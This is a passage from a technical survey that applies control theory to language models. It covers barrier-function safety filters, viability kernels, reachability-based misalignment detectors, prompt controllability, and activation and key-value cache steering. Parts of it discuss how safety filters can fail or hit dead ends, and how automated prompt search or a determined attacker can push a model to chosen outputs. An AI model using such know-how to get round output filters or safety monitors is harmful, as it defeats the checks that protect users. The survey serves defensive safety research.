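where $s \circ w$ is the string $s$ followed by $w$. The condition for the cache has the same form, with the pending token as part of the state. In an unedited model the string determines the cache, so the examples below use strings. (In the finite Markov chain of contexts, a single set of contexts can replace the family, but it takes no account of text that has dropped out of the window.)

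### Overwriting the vector makes any set invariant

Suppose a filter may replace $h_t$ with any vector. Given a non-empty set $C$, the filter can keep $h_t$ when it lies in $C$ and otherwise replace it with a vector from $C$. This rule makes $C$ forward invariant for every choice of $C$ and every transformer.

Forward invariance can hold even when the text is nonsense. As an extreme case, suppose $C$ contains only the last-layer vector that GPT-2-small computes after "The cat sat". The filter then imposes the same next-token probabilities at every step, so each new token is drawn independently from those that could follow "The cat sat".

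For the car, the invariant set was informative because the brakes were limited, so the set had to exclude every state from which braking would come too late. With an unlimited controller, there are no such states to exclude. BarrierSteer (Tran et al.) models the controller as unlimited, with the vector moving exactly as the controller directs.

A filter that overwrites vectors can still be useful if its classifier recognises harmful text, but the evidence for its usefulness is then the classifier's accuracy, and invariance adds no further evidence. To derive a claim about later text, the designer has to model how the edited vector leads to the next one, using the cache or the string as the state.

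### A clean record is not enough

The cache automatically has a property that resembles invariance. Pakniyat proved that appending a token never changes the earlier entries. If every entry passed a test when the model wrote it, every entry will still pass that test later unless someone edits the cache, so a filter only has to check the newest entry.

However, this property concerns only the past. The car that is 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second has only recorded positions in front of the wall. Later events won't change that record, but the car will still crash. Similarly, a text can contain nothing harmful yet but have no harmless continuation.

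### Working backwards through a token tree

The set that excludes such dead ends is the *viability kernel*, the largest set of states from which some sequence of allowed inputs keeps the system safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define it for AI agents under the name "maximal latent safe set". For texts of at most $N$ tokens, a designer can compute it backwards:

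$$K_N = S_N, \qquad K_n = \{\, s \in S_n : s \circ w \in K_{n+1} \text{ for at least one token } w \,\}.$$

Suppose a hotel's chatbot must not reveal room numbers. It has written "Her room is" and will write exactly two more tokens from this small tree:

| Next token | Probability | Final token |
|---|---|---|
| number | 0.5 | 214 (0.7) or 216 (0.3) |
| beside | 0.3 | 213 (0.9) or reception (0.1) |
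| near | 0.2 | 213 (0.1) or reception (0.9) |

Two of the six complete answers, "beside reception" and "near reception", are safe, and they make up the last set. One step earlier, "Her room is beside" and "Her room is near" are in the kernel because each has a safe continuation. "Her room is number" reveals nothing yet, but it is not in the kernel because both of its continuations give a room number. The starting text is in the kernel because two of its three continuations are.

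A filter that only checks whether the next text is still harmless lets "number" through half the time and then has no token left to allow, whereas one that uses the kernel blocks "number" at the start.

Blocking also distorts the probabilities of the safe answers. Once the filter has removed "number", it rescales the probabilities of "beside" and "near" to 0.6 and 0.4, and it allows only "reception" after either, so it writes "beside reception" 60 percent of the time. In the unfiltered model, "beside reception" makes up only $0.03/(0.03+0.18)$, or 14 percent, of the total probability of safe answers. The shares differ because the filter checks only whether a safe continuation exists, not how likely the model was to choose it. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes the same kind of distortion in code generation.

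The recursion also works with scores. Let $\ell(s)$ be non-negative on safe texts, and for texts shorter than $N$ tokens define

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_w V(s \circ w)\Big\},$$

with $V = \ell$ for complete texts. This *value function* gives the lowest score that the best possible continuation will meet, and the kernel is the set where $V \ge 0$. It is also a barrier function for which the filter always finds an allowed token. By definition, $V(s) \le \max_w V(s \circ w)$, so in the kernel the best token satisfies

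$$V(s \circ w) \ge V(s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,V(s).$$

An ordinary safety classifier has no such property. Computing $V$ exactly is infeasible for free text, since GPT-2-small's vocabulary already allows about 2.5 billion two-token continuations. Designers therefore have to rely on a fallback, rules with a known structure, or a learned approximation.

### Fallbacks and grammars

If the chatbot may end its answer at any point, "Her room is number" is no longer a dead end, because the unfinished sentence reveals nothing. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalizes this idea. An engineer starts with a small set in which a known controller keeps the system safe forever, then adds every state from which a backup controller can reach that set within a fixed time without leaving the safe region. A controller can also keep the system in the enlarged set. For a chatbot, the small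 set could contain finished answers, and the backup could be to write the end token. If the rule only forbids certain content, the enlarged set then includes every harmless prefix.

Stopping does not help when the harm comes from an omission, as when dosage instructions end before the warning. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed.

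Programs pose the same difficulty, because most unfinished programs are invalid, but their rules are precise enough for software to check whether a prefix can still become valid. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) uses an automaton in which every reachable state has a path to an accepting state, so a well-typed completion exists whenever the automaton accepts the prefix. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample a token, keep it if the program can still be completed, and otherwise sample another.

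*ChopChop* (2025), a framework for such constraints, distinguishes between *sound* and *complete* prefix checkers. A sound checker accepts only prefixes that have a valid completion, but it may reject some of those and so block valid programs. A complete checker accepts every prefix that has one, but may also accept some that don't.

Even a checker with both properties does not ensure that the model finishes the program. A model could open brackets forever, and every prefix would still have a valid completion. With a limit on length, a prefix with five open brackets is viable only if at least five tokens remain, so the safe sets have to depend on $n$.

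### Sampling

The filters in the last two subsections remove tokens. A filter that edits activations can only make a dangerous token very unlikely, because a softmax gives every token with a finite logit a positive probability. So if any token leads out of the safe set, a decoder that samples from the plain softmax has a positive probability of leaving the set.

The state is certain to stay in the set only if the decoder excludes every token that leads out of it. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely token, and top-$k$ sampling keeps the $k$ most likely. Neither guarantees invariance, because the most likely token may itself lead out of the set.

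Small probabilities add up over a long answer. If the chance of leaving is $\varepsilon$ at each token, the chance of leaving within $N$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the risk of exit is about 9.5 percent over 1,000 tokens and 63 percent over 10,000. Keeping the risk to 1 percent over 1,000 tokens requires $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.00001. The formula still gives an upper bound when the exit chance varies or the steps are dependent, as long as the chance of exit at the next step is at most $\varepsilon$ after every text that has stayed inside.

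Pakniyat proves a bound in the other direction for factual errors. If the next claim has at least probability $p$ of being wrong after any error-free series of claims, the chance of $M$ correct claims in a row is at most $(1-p)^M$. He points out that the final answer may still be right, because a later claim can correct an earlier one. Later output can't undo a disclosure, however, such as a chatbot revealing a room number.

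### A barrier on the text itself

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, put a barrier filter directly on the text. A language-constraint function $b$ scores the text $s$, and the filter keeps a token $w$ only if

$$b(s \circ w) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(s).$$

The filter sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. With $\alpha = 1$, it acts as a blacklist, removing every token that would make the score negative. Smaller values of $\alpha$ also remove tokens that would lower the score too quickly.

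The text is a genuine state, and the filter can compute each transition exactly because adding a token to a string involves no approximation. If the starting text has a non-negative score and the filter finds an allowed token at every step, the score never becomes negative. This also holds under random sampling, since forbidden tokens have probability zero.

The second condition, that an allowed token exists, is the weak point. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that their rescaled probabilities are the closest to the model's own, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all distributions that satisfy the constraint with certainty. The proof assumes that at least one token is allowed. In the hotel example, a score that only detects room numbers in the current text would lead this filter into the dead end after "number". The algorithm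 searches the vocabulary until it finds a set number of allowed tokens, and it does not specify what to do if too few exist. The theorem also covers only one token at a time, so it does not rule out the distortion of whole answers in the hotel example.

In the experiment, Llama 3 8B continued 50 openings from Reddit posts by up to 30 tokens. The barrier was a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". All the openings were positive, but the unfiltered model had continued each into a text that the classifier did not rate positive. GPT-5-mini then judged the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

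| | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

By construction, the classifier's score stayed non-negative in every filtered text. At every setting except $\alpha = 0$, GPT-5-mini's average rating for positiveness rose only from 0.24 to between 0.35 and 0.39. At $\alpha = 0$, the filter does not allow the score to fall, and it rejected about 350 candidate tokens for each one it added and produced strings such as "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". Invariance held for the set of texts the classifier counts as positive, but GPT-5-mini's ratings differed considerably from the classifier's judgments of which texts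 belong in that set.

One problem is that the classifier learned from whole texts but has to score fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue note that it may rate "It is a nice day." correctly but "It is a" inaccurately. Some sentences also begin badly and end well, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" Their second version therefore generates blocks of three tokens and tests only the end of each block. This is less restrictive, but the text may leave the safe set within a block, so the guarantee holds only at every third token.

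*RBCBF*, a 2026 method, escapes dead ends by backtracking. It estimates how risk has built up along the text, returns to an earlier prefix and corrects the token probabilities from there. In the hotel example, it could delete "number" and try again. This changes the transition rule, because text can shrink as well as grow. Backtracking also requires that nobody has read the deleted words and no tool has acted on them.

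### Steering the first token

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) show in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* that, under conditions they describe as mild, a controller that steers only the first token can turn almost any toxicity score into a barrier function. This is a much broader claim than those made for the text-based filters. Their aim is safe text, but their state is the set of all token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, evolving in layer time, which they treat as continuous.

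The barrier is $b = \theta - c(x_n)$, where $c$ scores the last token's vector for toxicity and $\theta$ is the highest score allowed. The controller moves $x_1$, and attention passes the effect on to $x_n$. An input $u$ therefore changes how fast the last vector moves but does not move it directly, just as a pedal changes a car's speed and only through it the position. For such systems, engineers use a *second-order* barrier, which adds a condition on the rate of change:

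$$b \ge 0, \qquad b_1 = \dot b + \alpha b \ge 0.$$

The filter keeps $b_1$ non-negative, and this in turn keeps $b$ non-negative.

The most important assumption is that the input can be arbitrarily large, as the car example shows. Let $b$ be the distance to the wall and let $\alpha = 1$. At 30 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, $b_1 = -20 + 30 = 10$, so the car satisfies both conditions. It still hits the wall because its brakes can decelerate it at only 5 metres per second squared. The two conditions are enough only if the braking force is unlimited, and Silvestre and colleagues likewise place no limit on the input $u$.

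A real transformer does not permit this. In their own layer-by-layer equations, normalisation returns the first token's vector to a fixed ellipsoid after every layer. However large the edit, its effect on the last token within one layer is therefore limited. The influence also shrinks with attention. For a single attention head, the effect of moving the first token is

$$\frac{\partial(\text{attention term of } x_n)}{\partial x_1} = a\,U\big[I + (x_1 - \bar x)\,x_n^\top P\big].$$

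Here $a$ is the attention weight that the last token gives to the first, $\bar x$ is the attention-weighted average of all token vectors, and $U$ and $P$ are weight matrices. If $a$ is 0.001, the first token has to move a thousand times as fast as it would if $a$ were 1 and the bracketed term were the same.

The proof works only if this matrix is invertible. Its determinant is a real analytic function of the weights and is not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of weights of measure zero. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, summarises the result as holding "for almost every choice of weights".

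The argument supports something weaker. It shows that for each *fixed* set of token vectors, almost all weights work. The exceptional weights can differ from one set of vectors to the next, and there are infinitely many sets. As an analogy, $w - x$ is non-zero for almost every $w$ once $x$ is fixed, but for any given $w$ it is zero at $x = w$. With one head and an invertible $U$, the matrix fails to be invertible wherever

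$$x_n^\top P\,(x_1 - \bar x) = -1,$$

which means that the first token's attention score is exactly 1 below the weighted average. A trained model could pass through such a point. The first token would then lose its influence in only one direction, so a more careful proof might close the gap.

The theorem also requires the toxicity score to be twice differentiable and have a non-zero gradient outside the interior of the safe set. The score should rate the text with the next token included. If the decoder always picks the most likely token, a small change in $x_n$ usually leaves that token and its rating unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Averaging the rating over all possible tokens, weighted by probability, would make it smooth, but a limit of 0.1 on the average would still allow a 10 percent chance of a token with toxicity 1.

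Finally, the guarantee holds only if the state starts inside the safe set, and it lasts only until the forward pass ends. Each new token creates a new starting point, and the theorem does not ensure that this point is in the safe set. The same limit applies to the filter of Singh and colleagues from the first section, which also steers the first token in layer time. Silvestre and colleagues leave the controller's design to future work and report no experiments.

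### Filters based on reachability

Reachability methods approximate the value function $V$ to try to detect dead ends before the text enters them. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, start with the key-value cache, which they call an exact state, but drop it because it grows too large. They instead use the layer-20 vector of the newest token and assume that it determines its own successor under greedy decoding. Their method, BRT-Align, therefore has the same problems as the token-time hidden state. A classifier for offensive language computes the safety score they train on from the entire text so far, so even that score is not a function of the layer-20 vector.

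Their value function also answers a different question from the viability kernel. It estimates the lowest score the model will reach *without* intervention:

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t} \ell(z_\tau).$$

A negative value means that the model would produce an offensive text without intervention, although some other continuation might be harmless. In the hotel example with greedy decoding, the starting text would get a negative value because the model would write "number 214". This makes the value suitable for an alarm. For steering, the filter tries random edits of limited size and picks the one with the highest $V$, but no theorem guarantees that any of these edits leads back to safety.

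The learned $V$ is nonetheless a useful detector. On Llama-2-7B, the main version flagged 98.5 percent of the offensive answers and 25 percent of the harmless ones. If 14 percent of answers are offensive, as Karnik and Bansal report for this model on the BeaverTails test prompts, about three in five alarms would be false. Steering made 54 percent (Falcon-7B) to 85 percent (Qwen2-1.5B) of previously offensive answers inoffensive, compared with 12 to 40 percent for SaP. The classifier used to measure success had also supplied the training scores. Steering also made the answers less coherent. For example, one included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

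Pandya and colleagues define harm by events outside the text, such as a collision or an empty bank account. Each time step is a complete action by an AI agent, and the state is an encoding of the agent's last $H$ observations and actions. When their filter expects an action to lead to failure, it substitutes one from a learned recovery policy instead of refusing. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, they report that the filter detected danger more reliably than filters trained on text labels.

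The formal guarantee depends on what the recent history reveals. Two users can have identical recent histories but different charges due tomorrow if an agent set up a yearly subscription for one of them more than $H$ steps ago. Pandya and colleagues mention a stricter version that requires safety in every situation compatible with the history, but they work with a single estimate for simplicity.

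Two features of the computation can also make an unsafe state look safe. Their recursion averages $V$ over possible next states. If an action leads to a value of 3 or −1 with equal probability, the average is 1, so the action may count as safe although it fails half the time. Both they and Karnik and Bansal also use a discounted recursion, which is easier to learn:

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma\,\min\{\ell(z_t),\, V(z_{t+1})\}.$$

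With $\gamma = 0.9$, a current score of 0.5 and a next value of −0.05, the result is $0.05 - 0.045 = 0.005$, so the state counts as safe one step before failure. This error disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the learning error remains. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which trains a similar filter for robots to follow safety rules written in ordinary language, states that the filter does not guarantee compliance with them.

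## What can prompts, activation edits and cache edits reach?

A safe set can be forward invariant only if some available input keeps the state inside it, so a filter's guarantee depends on its inputs as well as its state. The *reachable set* contains every state the system can be brought to from a given start, and it depends on which inputs are available. For example, a driver can take a parked car only where the road leads, while a crane can put the same car in a field.

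If a transformer's state is its key-value cache and the pending token, people can change it by typing tokens, editing activations during a forward pass, or editing the cache directly. The table compares these inputs for Gemma 3-4B.

| Input | Free choice per token | Effect on the cache | If a server rebuilds the cache from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed token | One vocabulary entry | Adds entries and leaves the old ones alone | The effect remains |
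| Activation edit at one layer | 2,560 numbers | Changes the token's entries in later layers | The effect disappears |
| Cache edit | Up to 69,632 numbers | Changes any entry | The effect disappears |

Nosrati and colleagues also list changes to the model's weights as a form of control. These changes alter the transition rule $F$, so they produce a different system with its own reachable sets.

### A chatbot as a shift register

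The first theory of what prompts can reach comes from Soatto and colleagues. They model a conversation as a *shift register*, a row of memory cells whose contents move along whenever something new arrives. The cells hold the last $C$ tokens. In each round, the model adds one token and the user adds one token $u$, so the two oldest tokens drop out:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_C) \;\to\; \big(x_3, \dots, x_C,\; f(x_1, \dots, x_C),\; u\big).$$

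Here $f$ is the model's reply without random sampling. (The paper's own equation shifts the tokens by one place, which would overwrite the user's previous token.) Soatto and colleagues call this sequence of tokens the "neural state", although it contains text and no hidden activations.

The last $\ell$ tokens are controllable if a user can produce any desired ending of that length from any starting context. For $\ell = 2$, the ending is one reply token followed by one user token. The user can type the second token freely, so the difficulty is getting the desired reply. This requires the map $f$ from contexts to replies to be *surjective*, which means that every token in the vocabulary is the reply to some context. For longer endings, every token must still be a possible reply when the later part of the context is already fixed.

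The sufficient condition is much stronger. For $\ell = 2$, it requires that, whatever the earlier context, each user token gets a different reply and every token is the reply to some user token. Ordinary language violates this. After "two plus two", a user could type "is" or "equals", and a competent model would reply "four" to both. The user and the model choose from the same finite vocabulary, so if two user tokens get the same reply, there is at least one other token the user cannot get as a reply in that round.

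Soatto and colleagues avoid such cases by moving from tokens to meanings. They define a *meaning* as a set of complete sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent, so "two plus two is four" and "two plus two equals four" can count as one meaning. They consider only sentences that someone could have composed from pieces of text on the internet, and they postulate that the model's transition map is effectively one-to-one and onto on this space of meanings. From this they conclude that a chatbot is controllable, in the sense that for every meaning, some prompts almost surely lead the bot to a sentence with that meaning. This control doesn't let the user choose the exact words or the activations.

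The conclusion depends on the postulate, which the paper describes as "the most fragile element" of its analysis and as too resource-intensive to test. It also concerns whole contexts, while the sufficient condition concerns single replies. For example, "What is two plus two?" and "How many legs does a horse have?" mean different things, but "four" answers both. The paper is best read as an early statement of what one would have to show.

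### Reaching a chosen token with a short prompt

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, replaced the postulate with measurements. Their state is the token string, and their input at each step is either a token or nothing, in which case the model generates one. Starting from a text $x_0$, an output $y$ is reachable with $k$ tokens if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens makes the model write $y$ immediately. With $R^k(x_0)$ as the set of such outputs, they call a model *$k$-$\epsilon$ controllable* on a dataset of pairs $(x_0, y)$ if

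$$\Pr\{\, y \notin R^k(x_0) \,\} \le \epsilon.$$

The probability is over the choice of pairs from the dataset. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, at least 97 percent of the pairs have a prompt of the allowed length that works. The decoder is greedy, so whether a prompt works for a given pair doesn't vary between runs.

The experiments used automated search to look for prompts of up to ten tokens for three models of the time, Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B. The starting texts came from Wikipedia, and every target was a single token.

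| Target token | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the article | Over 97% on all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | At least 85% on all three models |
| A token of random rank in the vocabulary | 46% on Falcon-7B |

These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. The first row is the easiest test, since the model often already assigns a high probability to the word that actually came next. In the last row, the prompt length needed for a reachable target hardly depended on how unlikely the token initially was.

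Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper bound on what a prompt can do to one attention layer. Consider one position of the fixed text $x_0$. Without a prompt, attention returns a weighted average $\bar v$ of the value vectors, and $g$ is the sum of the weights before they are scaled to add up to one. A prompt of $k$ tokens adds values $v_j$ with attention scores $s_j$, so the output becomes

$$y = \frac{g\,\bar v + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j} v_j}{g + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}.$$

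To hit a target $y^*$ exactly, the parts of the numerator perpendicular to $y^*$ must cancel. Let $\alpha$ be a limit on the scores and $v_{\max}$ a limit on the length of the values. The prompt's part then has length at most $k\,e^{\alpha} v_{\max}$, so the target is unreachable if

$$\|\bar v_\perp\| > \frac{k\,e^{\alpha}\,v_{\max}}{g}.$$

Suppose $g = 20$, $v_{\max} = 1$ and $\|\bar v_\perp\| = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound rules out prompts of up to three tokens. With $\alpha = 5$, it doesn't rule out even a one-token prompt. The limit $\alpha$ is a worst case, computed from the largest singular values of the query and key matrices and the largest token vectors, and real prompts may never approach it. The bound also covers only a single attention layer, without the residual connection, the MLP or the layers above.

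Pakniyat objects that Bhargava and colleagues use the prompt in two different ways. In their definition of the system, an input token continues the text, so a prompt $u$ turns "The cat sat" into "The cat sat $u$". In their experiments, the prompt comes first, as in "$u$ The cat sat", and so changes the initial condition. Adding a token at the end leaves all earlier cache entries unchanged, while adding one at the front changes the entries of every token after it. Bhargava and colleagues mention both orders in a footnote and call the choice largely a design decision. Their rates therefore measure what someone who writes the beginning of the context can achieve, such as the author of a system prompt. They didn't measure what a user who types after the system prompt can achieve.

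### Testing controllability by sampling

The more recent *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) also covers whole replies and several turns. Its open-source toolkit treats the model as a black box and estimates reachable sets from samples. Each time step is a turn, and the output is a measured property of the reply, such as its length or formality score. *GenCtrl* calls the latest reply the state, but its transition rule also takes all earlier replies and inputs, so only the whole dialogue passes the test for a state. The label doesn't affect the estimates, because the method runs complete dialogues and uses only the outputs.

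Scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so the toolkit divides the range into $N$ bins and tries to find every bin that the inputs can reach. If random inputs land in a bin with probability at least $p$, then $m$ independent dialogues miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any of the $N$ bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$, and to keep this below $\delta$ one needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

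For 10 bins and $p = \delta = 0.05$, that makes 104 dialogues. To move from reachability to controllability, the toolkit repeats the procedure from many opening texts and keeps the bins it reached from all of them.

In the main experiment, a simulated user asked for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the user reported the story's score and repeated the request. The goal was to reach every formality bin, within a tolerance of 0.1, from at least 90 percent of the openings in five turns or fewer. SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3-4B all failed without examples. With five examples in the first request, Qwen and Gemma succeeded, but SmolLM3 still failed.

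A controllable model doesn't necessarily do what the user asks. Controllability means that some request produces a formality of 0.3, even if that request is for a different value. Qwen3-4B came closest to producing the requested formality, with a median error of 0.09 for its typical opening, but the models often overshot the target after feedback. Larger Qwen models reached more of the range without examples, but the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. On other tasks, Gemma 3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an even or odd number or a string of a given length. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends on the model, the task and the opening.

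These results are consistent with the 97 percent that Bhargava and colleagues found, because their search could use any tokens, however meaningless, while the simulated user in GenCtrl could only fill in a template. The guarantee also ignores every output that the chosen inputs produce with probability below $p$. If only one prompt in a million produces a certain reply, the toolkit will almost certainly report that reply as unreachable. That is reasonable for predicting what ordinary users will get, but a determined attacker would search for that prompt.

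### Isolated points in a continuous space

Typed tokens can't make a cache controllable in the usual sense, because they can't bring it to every point of even a small region of its continuous space. From a given start, $n$ tokens lead to at most $V^n$ different caches, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. In GPT-2-small, two tokens add 36,864 coordinates to the cache but can produce at most about 2.5 billion different caches. These caches are isolated points and can't fill a region, which contains infinitely many points. Allowing prompts of any length makes the set of reachable caches infinite but still countable, so it still can't fill a region. Cheng and colleagues call this the "discrete bottleneck" and introduce their bins because of it.

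Storing numbers with finite precision changes little. In a 16-bit format, the cache entries that GPT-2-small adds for one token occupy 294,912 bits, but a user's choice among 50,257 tokens supplies fewer than 16 bits.

If the state is the token string, a user who can type without interruption can reach every string that begins with the current text. If the model keeps only the last $T$ tokens and recomputes everything from them, the user can replace the whole context by typing $T$ tokens. The finite chain of contexts is therefore controllable in the standard sense, unlike the same model with a continuous cache as its state.

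A safety filter therefore cannot use a token as the input $u$ in a method that needs small continuous corrections. A quadratic program might return the ideal correction, but there may be no token near it. The filter has to compare the next states that the available tokens produce, as the text-based filters in the previous section do. The gaps between the reachable points do little to stop an attacker, however, because a prompt only has to reach one point in a harmful region to cause harm.

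### The path of an activation edit

An activation edit adds real numbers to a vector, so its reachable set is continuous. However, it can affect later text only through the cache entries it changes in higher layers and the token that the decoder samples. In the example from the section on the cache, an edit to "sat" in GPT-2-small after layer 8 changes only that token's entries in layers 9 to 12. When the model then processes "on", it first reads changed entries in layer 9, so the keys and values of "on" change from layer 10 upwards. An edit after layer 12 changes no cache entries, so it can affect later text only through the sampled token.

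In Gemma 3-4B, an edit to one token's activations at one layer sets 2,560 numbers, while the cache holds 69,632 numbers for that token. An edit after layer 20 can affect the token's cache entries in the remaining 14 layers, which hold 28,672 numbers. Those entries are a smooth function of the 2,560 edited numbers, so they can vary in at most 2,560 independent directions, and almost all of their possible settings cannot be produced by any such edit. Separate edits before all 34 layers would set 87,040 numbers, more than the cache holds for the token. Even then, normalisation limits how large the keys and values can become, so the edits could not set them to arbitrary values.

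Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, followed such an edit through Qwen3-4B. They asked the model to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and with greedy decoding it answered 17. They then added about 1.8 to the activation of one neuron in layer 29 (of 36, numbered from 0), only at the last token before the answer. The model still wrote "1" first. They removed the edit before the model processed that digit, but it wrote "5" next instead of "7", making the answer 15.

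When the answers diverge, both runs have the same text and no edit is active. Without the earlier edit, "7" was about 1.5 times as likely as "5" at this point. With the edit, "7" was slightly less likely than "5". Huang and Liu confirmed that the edit had changed the token's cache entries only in layers 30 to 35. Exchanging all of these entries between the runs exchanged the results exactly, as expected, since the runs differed in nothing else. Exchanging only some of the entries showed that layers 32 and 33 carried about 68 percent of the shift between the two digits. In these two layers, exchanging only the values produced 54 percent of the full shift, and exchanging only the keys produced 14 percent. If, after the first digit, a server had rebuilt the cache from the text, the answer would have gone back to 17.

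The example shows how an edit can change an answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much such edits can do. Among 199 measured combinations of prompt and edit, this was the only one that changed the most likely answer, and Huang and Liu chose it for that reason. Before the edit, 17 and 15 were almost tied, with a log-probability margin of 0.39, compared with a median of nearly 20 across the eighteen prompts. On a new prompt, the same kind of edit lowered the margin between the digits only from 10.9 to 10.6, and the answer stayed 17.

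Huang and Liu also found that the immediate effect of a change poorly predicts its final effect. Two replacements of attention outputs in layer 33 made almost equal direct contributions to the margin, 0.022 and 0.023. By the end of the forward pass, the first had moved the margin by 0.153 and the second by 0.034. When Huang and Liu held the MLP outputs of the last two layers fixed, this gap of 0.119 shrank to 0.0025, so these MLPs' responses account for nearly all of it. An engineer who chooses an edit by its direct contribution to the logits could therefore misjudge its final effect by a factor of several.

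### Editing the cache directly

Editing the cache directly can set any entry to any value, so the continuous cache is controllable in one step. This is the unlimited controller from the section on invariance, and it has the same weakness. Almost no cache settings correspond to any text, and the designer needs to know which settings produce good behavior.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, use only a small part of this freedom. They want small models to reason step by step without being told to. They prepare pairs of prompts that contain the same worked examples, once with reasoning written by GPT-4o and once with only the answers. At every layer $l$, they take the difference between the keys of the two prompts at the final token, average it over all pairs, and do the same for the values. This gives steering vectors $S_l^k$ and $S_l^v$.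 When a new question arrives, they let the model process it and then change the entries of one token, once:

$$k_l \leftarrow k_l + c^k S_l^k, \qquad v_l \leftarrow v_l + c^v S_l^v.$$

The edit can change every number cached for that token, but once the vectors are fixed, the designer can adjust only the two strengths $c^k$ and $c^v$, which are the same for all layers.

Once the prompt's last token is in the cache, the model has already computed the probabilities for the first word of the answer, so editing the cache then can't change them. Belitsky and colleagues therefore end the prompt with a neutral token, such as a line break, and leave it pending until they have edited the cache. The model then processes this token using the changed entries.

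They argue that cache steering is more stable than activation steering. An edit to the residual stream passes through all later layers, which can amplify it, and most activation steering methods repeat the edit at every new token. Cached entries no longer pass through any layer, so each changes by exactly the intended amount. The effect can still grow from token to token, because new tokens attend to the edited entries and store what they read in their own cached entries. Speed is a clearer advantage. Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unedited model, while activation steering took about 15.

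The table gives accuracy in percent with greedy decoding on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on the math problems of GSM8K.

| Model | ARC, no steering | ARC, activation steering | ARC, cache steering | GSM8K, no steering | GSM8K, activation steering | GSM8K, cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 24.3 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 39.5 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 23.8 | 18.0 |
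| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.7 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.3 | 74.2 | 79.3 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.6 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 75.8 |

Across these and two other benchmarks, cache steering beat the unedited model in 20 of 24 combinations, often by a point or two. The gains on GSM8K disappeared under random sampling, where five of the six models did slightly worse with steering. Steering raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on a subset of MATH from 66.2 to 73.6 percent.

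The effect on the form of the answers was much larger. Average length rose from 156 to 297 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and roughly tripled for Phi-4-mini. The edit produced some kinds of text more reliably than others. With vectors from differently styled examples, SmolLM2-360M wrote numbered steps in 95 percent of its answers and analogies in 90 percent, but used bracketed premises in only 15 percent.

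For cache steering's original purpose, prompting works about as well. Belitsky and colleagues also tested a prompt that adds "Let's think step by step". Cache steering was more accurate than this prompt in 13 of the 24 combinations and less accurate in 11.

*Knowledge Packs* (2026), which gives a model facts as precomputed cache entries, also steers the cache once, when it builds the entries. It leaves the keys unchanged because rotary position encoding "makes key arithmetic destructive". A cached key already includes the rotation for its token's position, so a steering vector taken from position 50 has the wrong rotation at position 80. Belitsky and colleagues do edit keys, but varying $c^k$ between 0 and 0.4 made little difference in their test on Llama-3.2-1B. Huang and Liu's partial exchanges and the learned Cache Processor from the section on the cache also suggest that editing values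 is more effective than editing keys.

Changing a particular fact by editing the cache is harder. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) studies prompts with a field whose content changes, such as a customer's status. The cache entries before the field don't depend on it, and the measured difference was exactly zero. But when the experimenters edited the cached field directly, the model still decided as if the field had its old value. The paper's explanation is that later entries already contain conclusions the model drew from the field while reading the prompt. Attempts to delete a passage by removing only its own entries fail for the same reason.

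### Controllers that act only on the sampler

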